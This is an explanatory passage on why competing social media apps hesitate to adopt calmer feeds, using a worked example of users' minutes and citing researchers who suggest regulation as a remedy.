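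Competition makes it harder for a company to be the first to adopt a calmer feed. Suppose someone spends an hour a day on each of two apps. If one app adopts a calmer feed, it loses six of her minutes, four of which go to the other app. If both adopt one, each loses only two minutes overall. Whatever its rival does, each company keeps more of her time by leaving its feed alone, even if both would accept the smaller loss in return for more contented users. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of the researchers behind the Copenhagen experiment, sees little value in a better algorithm "if users just leave the platform", according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026).

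He and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary. A rule that applied to both apps would limit each one's loss to two minutes. Even without a rule, a company might switch to the calmer feed first if doing so kept enough people from leaving altogether, but it would need to run a test for a year or more to find out.
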